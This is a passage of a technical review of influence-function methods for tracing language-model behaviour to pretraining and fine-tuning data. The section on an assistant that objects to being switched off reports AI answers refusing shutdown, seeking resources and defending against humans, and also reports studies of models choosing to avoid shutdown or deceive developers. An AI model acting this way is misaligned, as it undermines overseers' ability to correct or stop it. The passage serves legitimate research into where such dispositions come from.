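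where $J$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and $H_{\hat y}$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. This treats the outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters, which is only accurate for small changes. In return, $G$ never has negative eigenvalues, so adding damping always makes it invertible. The true Hessian of a network that hasn't finished training offers no such guarantee.

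For a language model, $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. One can estimate this expectation with ordinary backpropagation.

EK-FAC ignores interactions between different weight matrices, so $G$ splits into separate blocks. Grosse and colleagues computed blocks only for the MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately, and held the attention weights fixed. The MLP layers contain most of the parameters, but this choice probably misses some influence through the attention weights.

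Even one block is enormous. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $a$ into an output vector $s = Wa$. For a single token, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta a^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to $s$. K-FAC, the method that EK-FAC refines, assumes that $a$ and $\delta$ are statistically independent. The block then factorises:

$$G_W \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top].$$

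The Kronecker product $\otimes$ builds a large matrix by multiplying each entry of $A$ by a full copy of $S$. $A$ describes which inputs tend to be active together, and $S$ does the same for the gradients at the output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, ignoring bias terms, the saving is as follows.

| What is stored | Entries | Memory at 4 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's own weights | 16.8 million | 67 megabytes |
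| The full block of $G$ | 281 trillion | 1.1 petabytes |
| The two factors $A$ and $S$ | 33.6 million | 134 megabytes |
| Everything EK-FAC needs for queries | 50.3 million | 201 megabytes |

The two factors have about 8.4 million times fewer entries than the full block. They also reduce the compute needed for inversion, because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. If $V$ is the query gradient for this layer, arranged in the same shape as $W$, then multiplying it by the inverse block gives $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. The two inverses are computed once and reused for every later query.

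The independence assumption fits transformers poorly, because each weight matrix acts on every token of a passage and the tokens' gradients are summed. In a 512-token passage, the variance of this sum along some direction is 512 times that of a single token if the gradients are independent, and $512^2$ times if they are identical. Directions related to grammar might vary almost independently from token to token, while directions related to the topic stay similar throughout the passage, so no single scaling factor is right for every direction.

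The eigenvalue correction addresses this. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors $q_i$ of $A \otimes S$, which are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, but it discards the eigenvalues, which give the amount of stretching. It measures these again from the data:

$$\Lambda_i = \mathbb{E}\left[(q_i^\top g)^2\right],$$

where $g$ is now the gradient summed over the whole passage. There is one such number per weight, which is why the last row of the table is three times the size of the layer itself.

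Damping adds $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue, so the component of the query gradient along $q_i$ is divided by $\Lambda_i + \lambda$. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. A direction with an average eigenvalue would lose about 9% of the weight it would have had without damping, while a direction with a thousandth of the average would lose about 99%. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they also split each factor into two smaller blocks to save memory, which reduced accuracy only slightly when they tried it on the 810-million-parameter model.

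Researchers still use much the same method. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) fits EK-FAC to MLP layers, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, also uses damped EK-FAC for the Hessian. It adds a normalisation step that divides each score by the size of the training gradient, because sentences with large gradients would otherwise dominate the ranking.

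### Finding candidate passages

Computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would cost about as much as pretraining itself, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars. A simple implementation would repeat that computation for every query. They tried two ways to reduce the cost.

TF-IDF filtering limits the search to passages that share words with the query. Grosse and colleagues ranked passages with a variant of BM25, a standard search formula that scores passages by the query words they contain and gives rarer words more weight, then computed influence scores for the top 10,000. Because the formula doesn't use the model, the filter can discard a passage that influenced the model in a relevant way but used different words. Filtering also makes queries hard to compare, since their top passages may differ only because the word search returned different candidates.

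Query batching scans unfiltered text instead. It computes the gradient of each passage once and compares it with many queries. All the query gradients have to fit in memory, so Grosse and colleagues multiplied each one by the inverse matrix and then compressed it to a rank-32 approximation. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this reduced the numbers stored per query from 16.8 million to 262,144. The compression hardly changed the scores.

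They scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or roughly 5 billion tokens. From the distribution of scores, they estimated that for most queries, 5 million random passages would be enough to find ten as influential as the ten best from the word filter. The scan covered only a fraction of the corpus, so there are probably more influential passages than the ones they report.

### A different yardstick

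Koh and Liang had checked their scores by deleting images and retraining a small classifier. Retraining a 52-billion-parameter model without one passage would be far too expensive, and it may also be the wrong comparison. Several studies had found that influence functions predict the effects of retraining poorly in neural networks. Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points* summarises a 2022 analysis by Bae and colleagues, who split the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five components and found that three account for most of it. According to Grosse and colleagues, these three arise because training a neural network doesn't reach the unique minimum that the formula assumes.

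Bae and colleagues proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained parameters $\theta^s$, whether or not training had converged, and asks which parameters minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \epsilon L(z_m,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The middle term rewards the model for predicting passage $z_m$ better. The term $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which for a language model measures how far the next-token predictions on text $i$ have moved from those of the trained model. The last term penalises moving the parameters. With $\epsilon = 0$, the solution is $\theta^s$. As $\epsilon$ grows from zero, the parameters move at the rate $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s)$, which is what the damped Gauss-Newton formula computes.

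The PBRF therefore describes a small change to a trained model that leaves its other predictions mostly the same. This is closer to training the model slightly more on one passage than to retraining it from scratch without that passage.

To test EK-FAC against the PBRF, Grosse and colleagues optimised the PBRF objective directly for small networks and, approximately, for the 810-million-parameter language model. In each setting they compared the results with estimated scores for 500 training points. EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, an older method that can need thousands of steps for each query, and was at least ten times faster. Both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. For a sentence about how economists measure inflation, the dot product ranked a glossary of terms for damaged cars first, and 10 of its top 50 passages contained a relevant keyword from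 the query, compared with 36 of EK-FAC's.

A good match with the PBRF shows that the approximations to the matrix do little harm, at least in a model of 810 million parameters. It doesn't show that the model learned the behaviour from the highest-scoring passages, and Grosse and colleagues leave open how well the PBRF captures real training. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by retraining much smaller models, and they note that earlier studies at the pretraining scale had only assumed it.

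### How concentrated influence is

An influence score here estimates how much the log-probability of the whole answer would change if one more copy of a passage were added to the training data. A score of 1 would multiply the answer's probability by $e$, or about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plot the distributions of scores for eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model. In these distributions, no passage reached 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A passage with a score of 0.1 makes the answer about 10% more likely, which is a tiny part of the increase needed for the model to produce several specific sentences.

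Influence was nevertheless very uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. However, a statistical test rejected this fit for two of the eight queries. Grosse and colleagues call the percentages crude because, if many small positive and negative influences cancel, counting only the positive ones overstates the importance of minor passages.

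Someone trying to remove a disposition by cleaning up the corpus could focus on the small share of passages that have much more influence than the rest, but 1% of 10 million passages is still 100,000, and no single passage seems to be essential to the disposition.

Famous quotations were a useful check because their source is known. Grosse and colleagues chose six passages that the assistant could complete from memory, and the top results for each contained the exact text. The top passage for the opening of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, compared with 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address. Tolstoy's line is much shorter, so there is less to predict. It also appears all over the web, so one more copy would change the model very little. A behaviour can therefore come entirely from pretraining text even when influence scores are low.

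For ordinary answers, Grosse and colleagues found no clear cases of the model copying a sentence or the flow of a whole paragraph. The word filter was the better tool for detecting copying, since copied text would share many words with the answer.

### Larger models, more abstract matches

The most consistent finding is that the top passages were more often about the same subject as the query in the 52-billion-parameter model than in the 810-million-parameter model, where they mostly shared a few words with it.

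In one query, the user suggested that the assistant let its "helpfulness module" and "harmlessness module" trade favours, and the assistant replied that this would encourage "a race to the bottom". The smallest model's top passage was an internet argument about parody that happened to contain the same phrase, while the largest model's top passage was an article about designing safe objectives for AI agents. Another query was a joke answer in which Justin Bieber was prime minister of Canada. All of the smallest model's top 50 passages contained keywords such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's top 50 were political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures.

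Mathematics and code followed the same pattern. For a word problem about a girl selling clips, one of the smallest model's top passages was from a lawsuit over the clips that secure a lift, while the largest model's top passage was a worked trigonometry problem. Simple facts were an exception, as even the smallest model's top passages for the inflation query often contained the relevant fact.

Grosse and colleagues selected these examples to some extent. They treated passages as spurious if a handful of tokens supplied nearly all their influence, because such passages often looked irrelevant, but they say it is unclear whether these passages reflect errors or real influence. For a few queries, they illustrate the pattern with the second, third or fourth passage instead of the first. As a broader check, they had crowdworkers read the top passages for seven queries, and the crowdworkers judged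 most of the passages relevant.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a less successful attempt on Pythia-2.8B, a public model with 2.8 billion parameters. It reused a query from the 2023 study, in which a user asks the assistant about its objective function. The passages EK-FAC ranked highest were poor matches, and much of their score came from words they shared with the query. Repeating the calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. This instability is a concern, because EK-FAC samples from the model's predictions and is therefore somewhat random. The poor matches are less surprising, because the search covered only 400 passages, while Grosse and colleagues scanned 10 million. Influence is so unevenly distributed that a sample of 400 will rarely include anything important. Grosse and colleagues had also found a reliance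 on shared words in their own smaller models.

Grosse and colleagues also tested influence across languages. They took the ten most influential English passages for each of two English queries, one about being shut down and one about the composition of water, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and rescored the same passages. In the smallest model the passages had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew steadily with model size. Two queries are a small sample, but the result suggests that large models can transfer what they learn from English text to answers in other languages. If so, an audit of a Korean-language assistant that searched only Korean text could miss much of the training data that shaped it.

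### Word order and layers

Influence depended heavily on word order. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues tested this with invented facts, such as that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They wrote synthetic training sentences and computed the influence each would have. Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped, and deleting the description of the office didn't change the influence that remained. That remaining influence seems to have come from the name alone.

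The same effect appeared in translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, Grosse and colleagues took English passages followed by their Mandarin translations and swapped the order. They report that this cut the influence by at least a factor of ten, but in the one example they print in full, it fell by about a factor of four, from 0.116 to 0.030. A passage with only the Mandarin text had an influence of 0.020.

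Their explanation is that a transformer processes the words it has already read in its lower layers and forms its prediction in the upper ones, so learning to predict "was the first president" after a name updates different parameters from learning to predict the name after that phrase. They add that the effect may be specific to influence functions, which describe small changes around the final parameters, and that the full course of training could still connect the two orders. For dispositions, the order effect would favour text in which a situation comes before a response to it, as in fiction and dialogue.

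EK-FAC's separate blocks also let Grosse and colleagues divide each score by layer. Averaged over 50 queries and their top 500 passages, influence was spread almost evenly through the 52-billion-parameter model. Individual types of query differed:

- For simple facts and memorised quotations, influence was concentrated in the upper layers.
- For mathematics, code and translation, it was concentrated in the middle layers.
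- For role-play, it was mostly in the middle layers, with some in the lower and upper ones.

Ranking passages by the middle third of the layers alone tended to produce the most abstract matches. For a query in which the assistant says it wants to "survive and thrive", ranking by the upper layers turned up a management text that contained those words, while ranking by the middle layers turned up an article about machines resisting being switched off. To reduce computation, many earlier studies had used only the last layer, which would miss passages like that article.

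### An assistant that objects to being switched off

Three of the queries involve behaviour close to what people mean by a disposition. In each, an early research version of Anthropic's assistant answered like a dangerous AI.

| User's request | Assistant's answer | Top passages, 810 million parameters | Top passages, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to being shut down | Does not consent, enjoys living and learning | Church history and Israeli politics, with phrases such as "continue existing" | The ship's computer Hal pleading with a departing crew; a man dying of thirst who meets a snake |
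| Plan the production of many paperclips, thinking like a superintelligent agent | Build factories, defend them against shutdown, continue until resources run out | A page that repeats the word "paper" | An essay on a game about a paperclip-making AI; articles on the risks of AI |
| State its goals | Become superintelligent, gain resources, defend itself against humans | Minecraft server instructions that mention hostile players | An article about a robot that disables its off switch so that it can fetch coffee |

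Grosse and colleagues describe the largest model's passages for the shutdown query as mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves in a lifelike way. The ten top passages they print are more mixed. Four involve a talking machine. One of these features Hal, and the others feature a household assistant that won't unlock the front door for its owner, a robot visitor taking questions online, and a scripted chatbot that denies feeling fear or anger. Three concern survival or consent, including the man with the snake and an argument that nobody can be forced to donate bone marrow. The other three are a dialogue about one-dimensional beings, a complaint about American policy on terrorism, and a story about a car dealer who loses a truck. The terrorism text includes the words "dependence on the continuation of", which nearly match a phrase in the assistant's answer, so some word matching apparently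 persists even at 52 billion parameters.

Grosse and colleagues conclude from these three queries that the role-play probably comes from imitation. In their view, the model was trained on stories about AIs that want to survive and essays about why AIs might, and it reproduced the pattern without copying the sentences. They consider the results weak evidence that the model was not planning how to achieve goals of its own, since planning might have made passages about complex plans influential, and they found no such influential passages. They don't rule out planning, because the ability to plan could come from so many passages that none stands out. They prefer imitation partly because it is the simpler explanation.

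The evidence for imitation is weaker than it looks, because the influence score only measures how much a training passage makes the text of the answer more predictable. Training on stories about AIs that don't want to die makes a similar answer more predictable, whatever led the assistant to write it. An assistant that really was planning for its own survival, and said so in the same words, would get the same list of passages.

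The analysis also doesn't compare refusal with consent. A passage about a computer and its crew discussing shutdown could raise the score by making both answers more likely, without favouring refusal over consent. The chatbot script that denies feeling fear seems just as compatible with calm consent. Scoring the log-probability of refusing minus that of consenting would come closer to measuring a disposition to refuse, and averaging over many prompts would also help. *Concept Influence* (2026) argues that scoring single test examples can favour passages with similar wording over passages with similar meaning, and uses interpretable structures inside the model to score more abstract behaviour.

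### Scores computed without the fine-tuning

Grosse and colleagues scored pretrained models, so their results concern how a response came to be in the model's "initial repertoire". They don't explain why the fine-tuned assistant gave that response instead of another. The pretrained models were also smaller than the one behind the assistant, which adds further doubt about how well the results apply to it, because the influential passages changed so much between 810 million and 52 billion parameters.

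Changing the pretraining text and seeing what the assistant does is a more direct test of the imitation hypothesis. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, with the filtering experiment that co-author O'Brien described in response to Rosser and Lee. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, which took about 20,000 GPU hours per model. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, including fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and replaced the flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data with other text from the same corpus. Then they gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned (for example, avoiding shutdown or deceiving a developer).

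Before fine-tuning, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text did so 31% of the time. On a second set of questions, which drew on textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%. Text about AI therefore seems to make a base model more likely to act like the AIs in it, as Grosse and colleagues had inferred. The effect is partial, though, and even the unfiltered model slightly preferred the aligned action, since choosing at random would give 50%. The filter removed essays, news and research as well as fiction, so the result can't show whether stories like Hal's were responsible.

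Tice and colleagues gave another model extra synthetic documents about misaligned AIs, amounting to about 1% of its training text. Before fine-tuning, these documents raised its rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on questions related to them, and made no difference on the textbook questions. After identical fine-tuning, this model was less misaligned than the one that had never seen the extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The reversal may not be robust, because other ways of adding such documents left the fine-tuned model more misaligned, and the error bars cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

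If this effect is real, an influence score could be accurate for the base model but have the wrong sign for the assistant. The extra documents would correctly score as causes of misaligned answers before fine-tuning, but an auditor who removed them for that reason would make the assistant worse. Grosse and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be harder to analyse than pretraining because its result depends heavily on which of many possible solutions the optimiser favours, which their influence formula doesn't model.

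## Carrying influence from pretraining through fine-tuning

Scoring a pretraining document by its effect on the finished assistant requires knowing how much of a small change in the base model survives fine-tuning. If fine-tuning always reached a unique minimum, none of the change would survive. Chen and colleagues therefore treat fine-tuning as if it penalized moving away from the pretrained parameters, although developers don't train with this penalty. A constant $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength.

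### The two-stage formula

Let $\theta_p$ be the base model's parameters, $\theta_f$ the final model's, and $L_{pt}$ and $L_{ft}$ the average losses of the two stages. Giving a pretraining document $z_m$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the base model to $\theta_p(\epsilon)$. The final model is then

$$\theta_f(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; L_{ft}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_p(\epsilon)\rVert^2.$$

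The document enters only through the starting point. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla L_{ft}(\theta_f) + \alpha(\theta_f - \theta_p) = 0.$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ and collecting terms gives

$$\frac{d\theta_f}{d\epsilon} = \alpha\,(H_{ft} + \alpha I)^{-1}\,\frac{d\theta_p}{d\epsilon},$$

where $H_{ft}$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and $I$ is the identity matrix. The last factor is the familiar single-stage result for pretraining, $-H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta_p)$. For a measurement $f$ on the query, the chain rule then gives

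$$I_f(z_m) = -\alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_f)^\top (H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1} H_{pt}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta_p).$$

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. It starts with the document's gradient on the base model, which the inverse pretraining Hessian converts into a shift in the parameters. The factor $\alpha(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}$ keeps the part of the shift that survives fine-tuning, and the query gradient converts that part into a change in the answer. Chen and colleagues write the penalty without the ½, so their version has $2\alpha$ wherever $\alpha$ appears here.

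They also derived a version for models whose pretrained layers stay frozen while fine-tuning trains new layers on top. This version needs no penalty, because the frozen layers carry the document's effect forward unchanged. The document affects the answer directly through the frozen layers and indirectly through how the new layers adapt to them. Fine-tuning a chat model usually updates the whole network, so the version with the penalty is the relevant one for assistants.

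### What fine-tuning leaves in place

With a single parameter, the factor for surviving fine-tuning is an ordinary fraction. Suppose pretraining left the parameter at $a$, and the fine-tuning loss is $\frac{h}{2}(\theta-b)^2$, which has its minimum at $b$ and curvature $h$. The penalised minimum is

$$\theta_f = \frac{h}{h+\alpha}\,b + \frac{\alpha}{h+\alpha}\,a.$$

The pretrained value therefore has a weight of $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$ in the final value. For $\alpha = 0.25$, this weight is 20% if $h = 1$ and 96% if $h = 0.01$. With $a = 5$ and $b = 10$, the parameter ends at 9 in the first case and at about 5.2 in the second, although 10 fits the fine-tuning data best in both.

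Low curvature means that the fine-tuning loss hardly rises when the parameter moves away from its best value. The final model therefore keeps from pretraining whatever the fine-tuning data barely constrain. In a network with many parameters, the same fraction applies separately along each eigenvector of $H_{ft}$. This expresses mathematically Google DeepMind's hypothesis that a model relies on pretraining where its fine-tuning data leave behaviour underspecified.

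A fine-tuning set without political examples can still constrain political behaviour. Answers about code and politics rely on many of the same parameters, so coding data can fix a direction in parameter space that also matters for politics. The formula accounts for this through the query gradient, which measures how much the answer depends on each direction.

Fine-tuning can reverse the sign of a document's effect. Suppose the log-probability $f$ of an answer depends equally on two directions, so its gradient is $(1, 1)$ in both the base and the final model. A document that shifts the base model by $(1, -0.5)$ raises $f$ by 0.5. With the curvatures from the example above, fine-tuning keeps 20% of the first shift and 96% of the second, leaving $(0.2, -0.48)$, which lowers $f$ by 0.28. The extra documents about misaligned AIs that Tice and colleagues added may have had their effect reversed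 in this way, though the result could have another explanation.

### The missing factor

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, adapted the method to language models with billions of parameters. The formula in their main text omits the leading factor $\alpha$. Their appendix derives the formula with $\alpha$, then drops it because they only need to rank documents. They also drop the minus sign, which only changes the sign convention.

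Omitting $\alpha$ doesn't change how documents rank for a given query and a given $\alpha$, because the factor would multiply every document's score by the same positive number, but it does change the absolute scores. In the one-parameter example, the shortened formula gives $1/(h+\alpha)$, which is 0.8 for $h = 1$ and about 3.85 for $h = 0.01$. Read as shares, these numbers would attribute 80% and 385% of the final value to pretraining, when the correct figures are 20% and 96%.

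The shortened formula also gives the wrong score at both extremes of $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the starting point stops mattering wherever the fine-tuning loss has any curvature, so the score should approach zero, which is the problem Chen and colleagues began with. The shortened formula approaches $1/h$ instead. As $\alpha$ becomes very large, fine-tuning can no longer move the model, so the score should approach the single-stage score on the base model. The full formula does this, but the shortened one falls to zero. Dividing credit between pretraining and fine-tuning therefore requires both the factor and a defensible value for $\alpha$.

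### Tests on small image classifiers

Chen and colleagues compared their influence scores with the effects of deleting pretraining images, using two image datasets. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs, they pretrained a network to tell birds from frogs and fine-tuned it on the other eight classes. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, they pretrained on 0 to 3 and fine-tuned on 4 to 9. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 images. They summed a pretraining image's scores over the test set, then removed the image, repeated both training stages and measured the change in test loss.

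| Dataset | Pretrained layers during fine-tuning | Correlation between score and measured change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Frozen | 0.62 |
| MNIST | Frozen | 0.47 |
| MNIST, with identity matrices in place of the Hessians | Frozen | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Updated, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.40 |

The Hessians clearly matter, since the correlation on MNIST falls from 0.47 to 0.17 without them. Only the last row tests the penalty. A correlation of 0.40 means a straight-line fit to the scores would explain about 16% of the variation in the measured changes.

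Chen and colleagues also started the repeated runs from the weights of models they had already trained, and continued for only 100 steps on MNIST and several thousand on CIFAR-10. This reduces the noise from random initialisation, which would otherwise hide the effect of one image. But it favours a method that predicts small local changes, and the extra steps may not fully remove what the network already learned from an image.

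Using the scores to clean the pretraining data changed accuracy so little that the differences could easily be chance. When Chen and colleagues deleted the 10% of CIFAR-10 pretraining images that scored as most harmful, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 58.15% to 58.36%. When they deleted a random 10% instead, it fell to 58.08%.

The average size of the influence scores was 0.055 when fine-tuning used the same task as pretraining, telling birds from frogs, and 0.025 when the new task was telling cars from deer. In another experiment, which updated the pretrained layers, tripling both the number of fine-tuning examples and the number of steps lowered the average from 0.22 to 0.15. The paper concludes that more fine-tuning weakens the influence of pretraining data.

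That conclusion is plausible, but the formula isn't well suited to showing it. It doesn't include the number of steps, and because $L_{ft}$ is an average, adding examples of the same kind doesn't systematically increase its curvature. If $\alpha$ stayed the same, the scores must have fallen for an indirect reason. For example, a better-trained model may have smaller gradients on the test images.

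Their one language experiment used ELMo, an early language model with 93.6 million parameters. They froze it and trained a small classifier on top to judge the sentiment of tweets about a Republican presidential debate. Scoring took 0.94 seconds per pretraining sentence, so scoring all 30 million sentences in the corpus one at a time would have taken nearly 11 months. They scored a random 1,000 instead. For a tweet about Jeb Bush's tax cuts, the most influential of these was about Gordon Brown recommending a handover of security control in five provinces. There is no obvious way to check this result, and a sample of 1,000 would probably miss the most important sentences.

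### Two-stage scores for language models

Bao and colleagues made the calculation feasible by fitting EK-FAC twice, to the base model on pretraining text and to the final model on fine-tuning data. They multiplied the document's gradient at the base model by one of the resulting inverse matrices and the query's gradient at the final model by the other, then took the dot product. For an MLP layer, whose weight matrices aren't square, each set of stored factors takes up 5.25 times as much space as the weights.

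To avoid computing gradients for the whole corpus, they first select documents whose sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) are close to the query's. This can find paraphrases that Grosse and colleagues' word filter would miss. It still discards documents on unrelated subjects, a serious limitation for tracing dispositions, because a habit such as agreeing with the user could come from text on any subject.

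Their first experiment tested only the matrix approximation, in a single stage of training. They trained a transformer with about 1.6 million parameters in its attention and MLP layers on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English text, and scored 500 training passages for each of ten queries. They compared the results with those from conjugate gradient, a slower iterative way to multiply by the inverse matrix.

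| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradient | Set-up time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | (reference) | None | 15 minutes |
| EK-FAC, MLP and attention layers | 0.61 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP layers only | 0.52 | 1.1 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | None | 1.25 hours |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.22 | None | 5.8 seconds |
| TRAK | 0.01 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

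EK-FAC offers the best compromise here between speed and agreement with the reference. But the table compares approximations with one another, not with a retrained model. This makes it an especially unfair test of TRAK, which uses compressed gradients and aims to predict the results of retraining. Bao and colleagues also report that the attention layers contribute only 14.5% of the total influence, but that figure matches the relative drop in correlation when they leave those layers out, which is not the same as the layers' share of influence.

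### Tracing facts in BLOOMZ

The main test of the two-stage score used BLOOM-560m, an open model with 560 million parameters, and BLOOMZ-560m, the same model after fine-tuning on a wide range of instructions. Bao and colleagues asked BLOOMZ factual questions, such as where a person was born, and checked whether the score ranked sentences that state the fact above others. The candidates for each question were the correct sentences, the 100 best matches from BM25, 100 random sentences with the same answer and 100 other random sentences. They ran three trials of 200 questions each.

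With damping of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$, the two-stage score ranked the first correct sentence higher and placed more correct sentences in the top ten than BM25, the single-stage score, a comparison of the models' internal states or a plain dot product of gradients. With damping of $10^{-4}$, the two influence scores performed similarly to the dot product. Heavy damping outweighs the differences in curvature, so the inverse matrices become nearly proportional to the identity matrix and both scores become close to a dot product. Even the best method missed many of the correct sentences.

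Bao and colleagues absorb $\alpha$, which sets the assumed pull towards the pretrained parameters, into the damping of the fine-tuning matrix. Reducing the damping from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ therefore also lowers the maximum assumed pull by a factor of 10,000. The better rankings at the lower damping could come from a more accurate inverse, a more realistic account of fine-tuning, or both.

The single-stage score in this comparison used only the fine-tuned model, even for the gradients of the pretraining sentences. Grosse and colleagues instead computed everything on the pretrained model. The baselines did not include that version, so it is unclear whether the advantage over the single-stage score comes from tracking the document's influence through fine-tuning or just from taking its gradient at the pretrained model.

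A method can also score well on the benchmark by finding a sentence that states a fact, even if the model didn't learn the fact from it. The sentences come from a separate dataset, which stands in for the Wikipedia part of BLOOM's pretraining corpus. Bao and colleagues confirmed that 96.81% of the entities used as answers appear in that part of the corpus, but this doesn't show that BLOOMZ knew the facts. Its top three guesses included the right answer for only 45.85% of the questions, so for many questions there may have been no knowledge to trace.

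Bao and colleagues infer from the accuracy figures that fine-tuning taught BLOOMZ to understand questions and use what it already knew, while adding hardly any knowledge. The base model scored only 5.08% on the same questions, but the two models were almost level at filling in a missing word in a sentence from the dataset, with 25.48% before fine-tuning and 26.27% after. If this inference is right, this is a clear case of elicitation, and the pretraining corpus is the right place to look for the facts. Alternatively, the fine-tuning prompts may have contained some of the same facts in question-and-answer form.

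### The fortune cookie and its source

The largest model Bao and colleagues studied was dolly-v2-3b, a fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B. When they asked it where fortune cookies originated, it answered China. The Wikipedia article on fortune cookies had the highest two-stage score of any Wikipedia article. According to that article, the cookies are not a tradition in China and most likely derive from ones made by Japanese immigrants to the United States.

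Bao and colleagues correctly describe the article as highly relevant, but their search had already narrowed the candidates to articles close in meaning to the query. And if the model had learned the article's content, it would have given a different answer. The high score may reflect how often the article mentions fortune cookies together with Chinese restaurants and China, which makes the words of the wrong answer easier to predict. Such a result could help a user check an answer against a good source, but it doesn't show where the error came from.

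A second example is closer to a disposition. Bao and colleagues asked the model for a toxic comment about Asians, and it produced a dehumanising one. The top pretraining passage was a facetious dictionary entry that praises Chinese food and complains about an "Asian Chopstick Mafia". It shares the answer's subject and some of its hostility, but contains nothing like its dehumanising language. The passage also doesn't explain why the model complied with the request, which is a separate question from where it learned to write insults.

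### Whether closeness justifies the penalty

The two-stage formula assumes that fine-tuned parameters stay near the pretrained ones, and Bao and colleagues checked this for two pairs of models. Fine-tuning moved the weights by at most 8% of the length of the pretrained weight vector. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the penalty would have added 0.0184 to BLOOMZ's final training loss of 1.6132 and 0.0047 to dolly's final loss of 0.8209. Bao and colleagues consider both additions negligible.

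A small distance between the base and fine-tuned parameters doesn't show that the penalty describes fine-tuning correctly. The formula depends on how far the final parameters would move if the base model moved, and the distance travelled in one training run doesn't determine that. Suppose fine-tuning converges fully to $b$, and $b$ happens to lie close to $a$. The distance is tiny, but fine-tuning would reach $b$ from any starting point, so the pretrained share is zero. If fine-tuning instead pushed every starting point by the same large amount, the distance would be large, but the differences between starting points would be unchanged.

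The small extra loss isn't reassuring either, because any penalty adds little to the loss if $\alpha$ is small enough. A small $\alpha$ also implies that little of a change to the base model survives fine-tuning. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, a direction with a fine-tuning curvature of 0.01 keeps only 1% of the change.

A more direct test doesn't require repeating pretraining. One could nudge the base model's parameters in several directions, repeat the same fine-tuning from each altered model, and measure how much of each nudge remains. This would show whether a single value of $\alpha$ fits all directions and, if so, what that value is.

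### Following the path of training

Another approach, called unrolled differentiation, drops the penalty and follows the steps that training took. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, each step subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient from the parameters. A small change in the parameters before step $k$ is therefore multiplied by $I - \eta H_k$ during that step, where $H_k$ is the Hessian on the current batch. Multiplying the change by the matrix for each remaining step in turn gives its effect on the final model. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that this method doesn't require training to have converged.

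The exact calculation needs the parameters from every training step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that, to their knowledge, the largest model unrolled exactly had 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. It also treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent. It can then estimate the averages from a handful of saved checkpoints.

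With pretraining as the first segment and fine-tuning as the second, SOURCE estimates the effect of giving a pretraining document extra weight as

$$\frac{d\theta_f}{d\epsilon} \approx -\exp(-\eta_2K_2\bar H_2)\,\big(I - \exp(-\eta_1K_1\bar H_1)\big)\bar H_1^{-1}\,\bar g_1.$$

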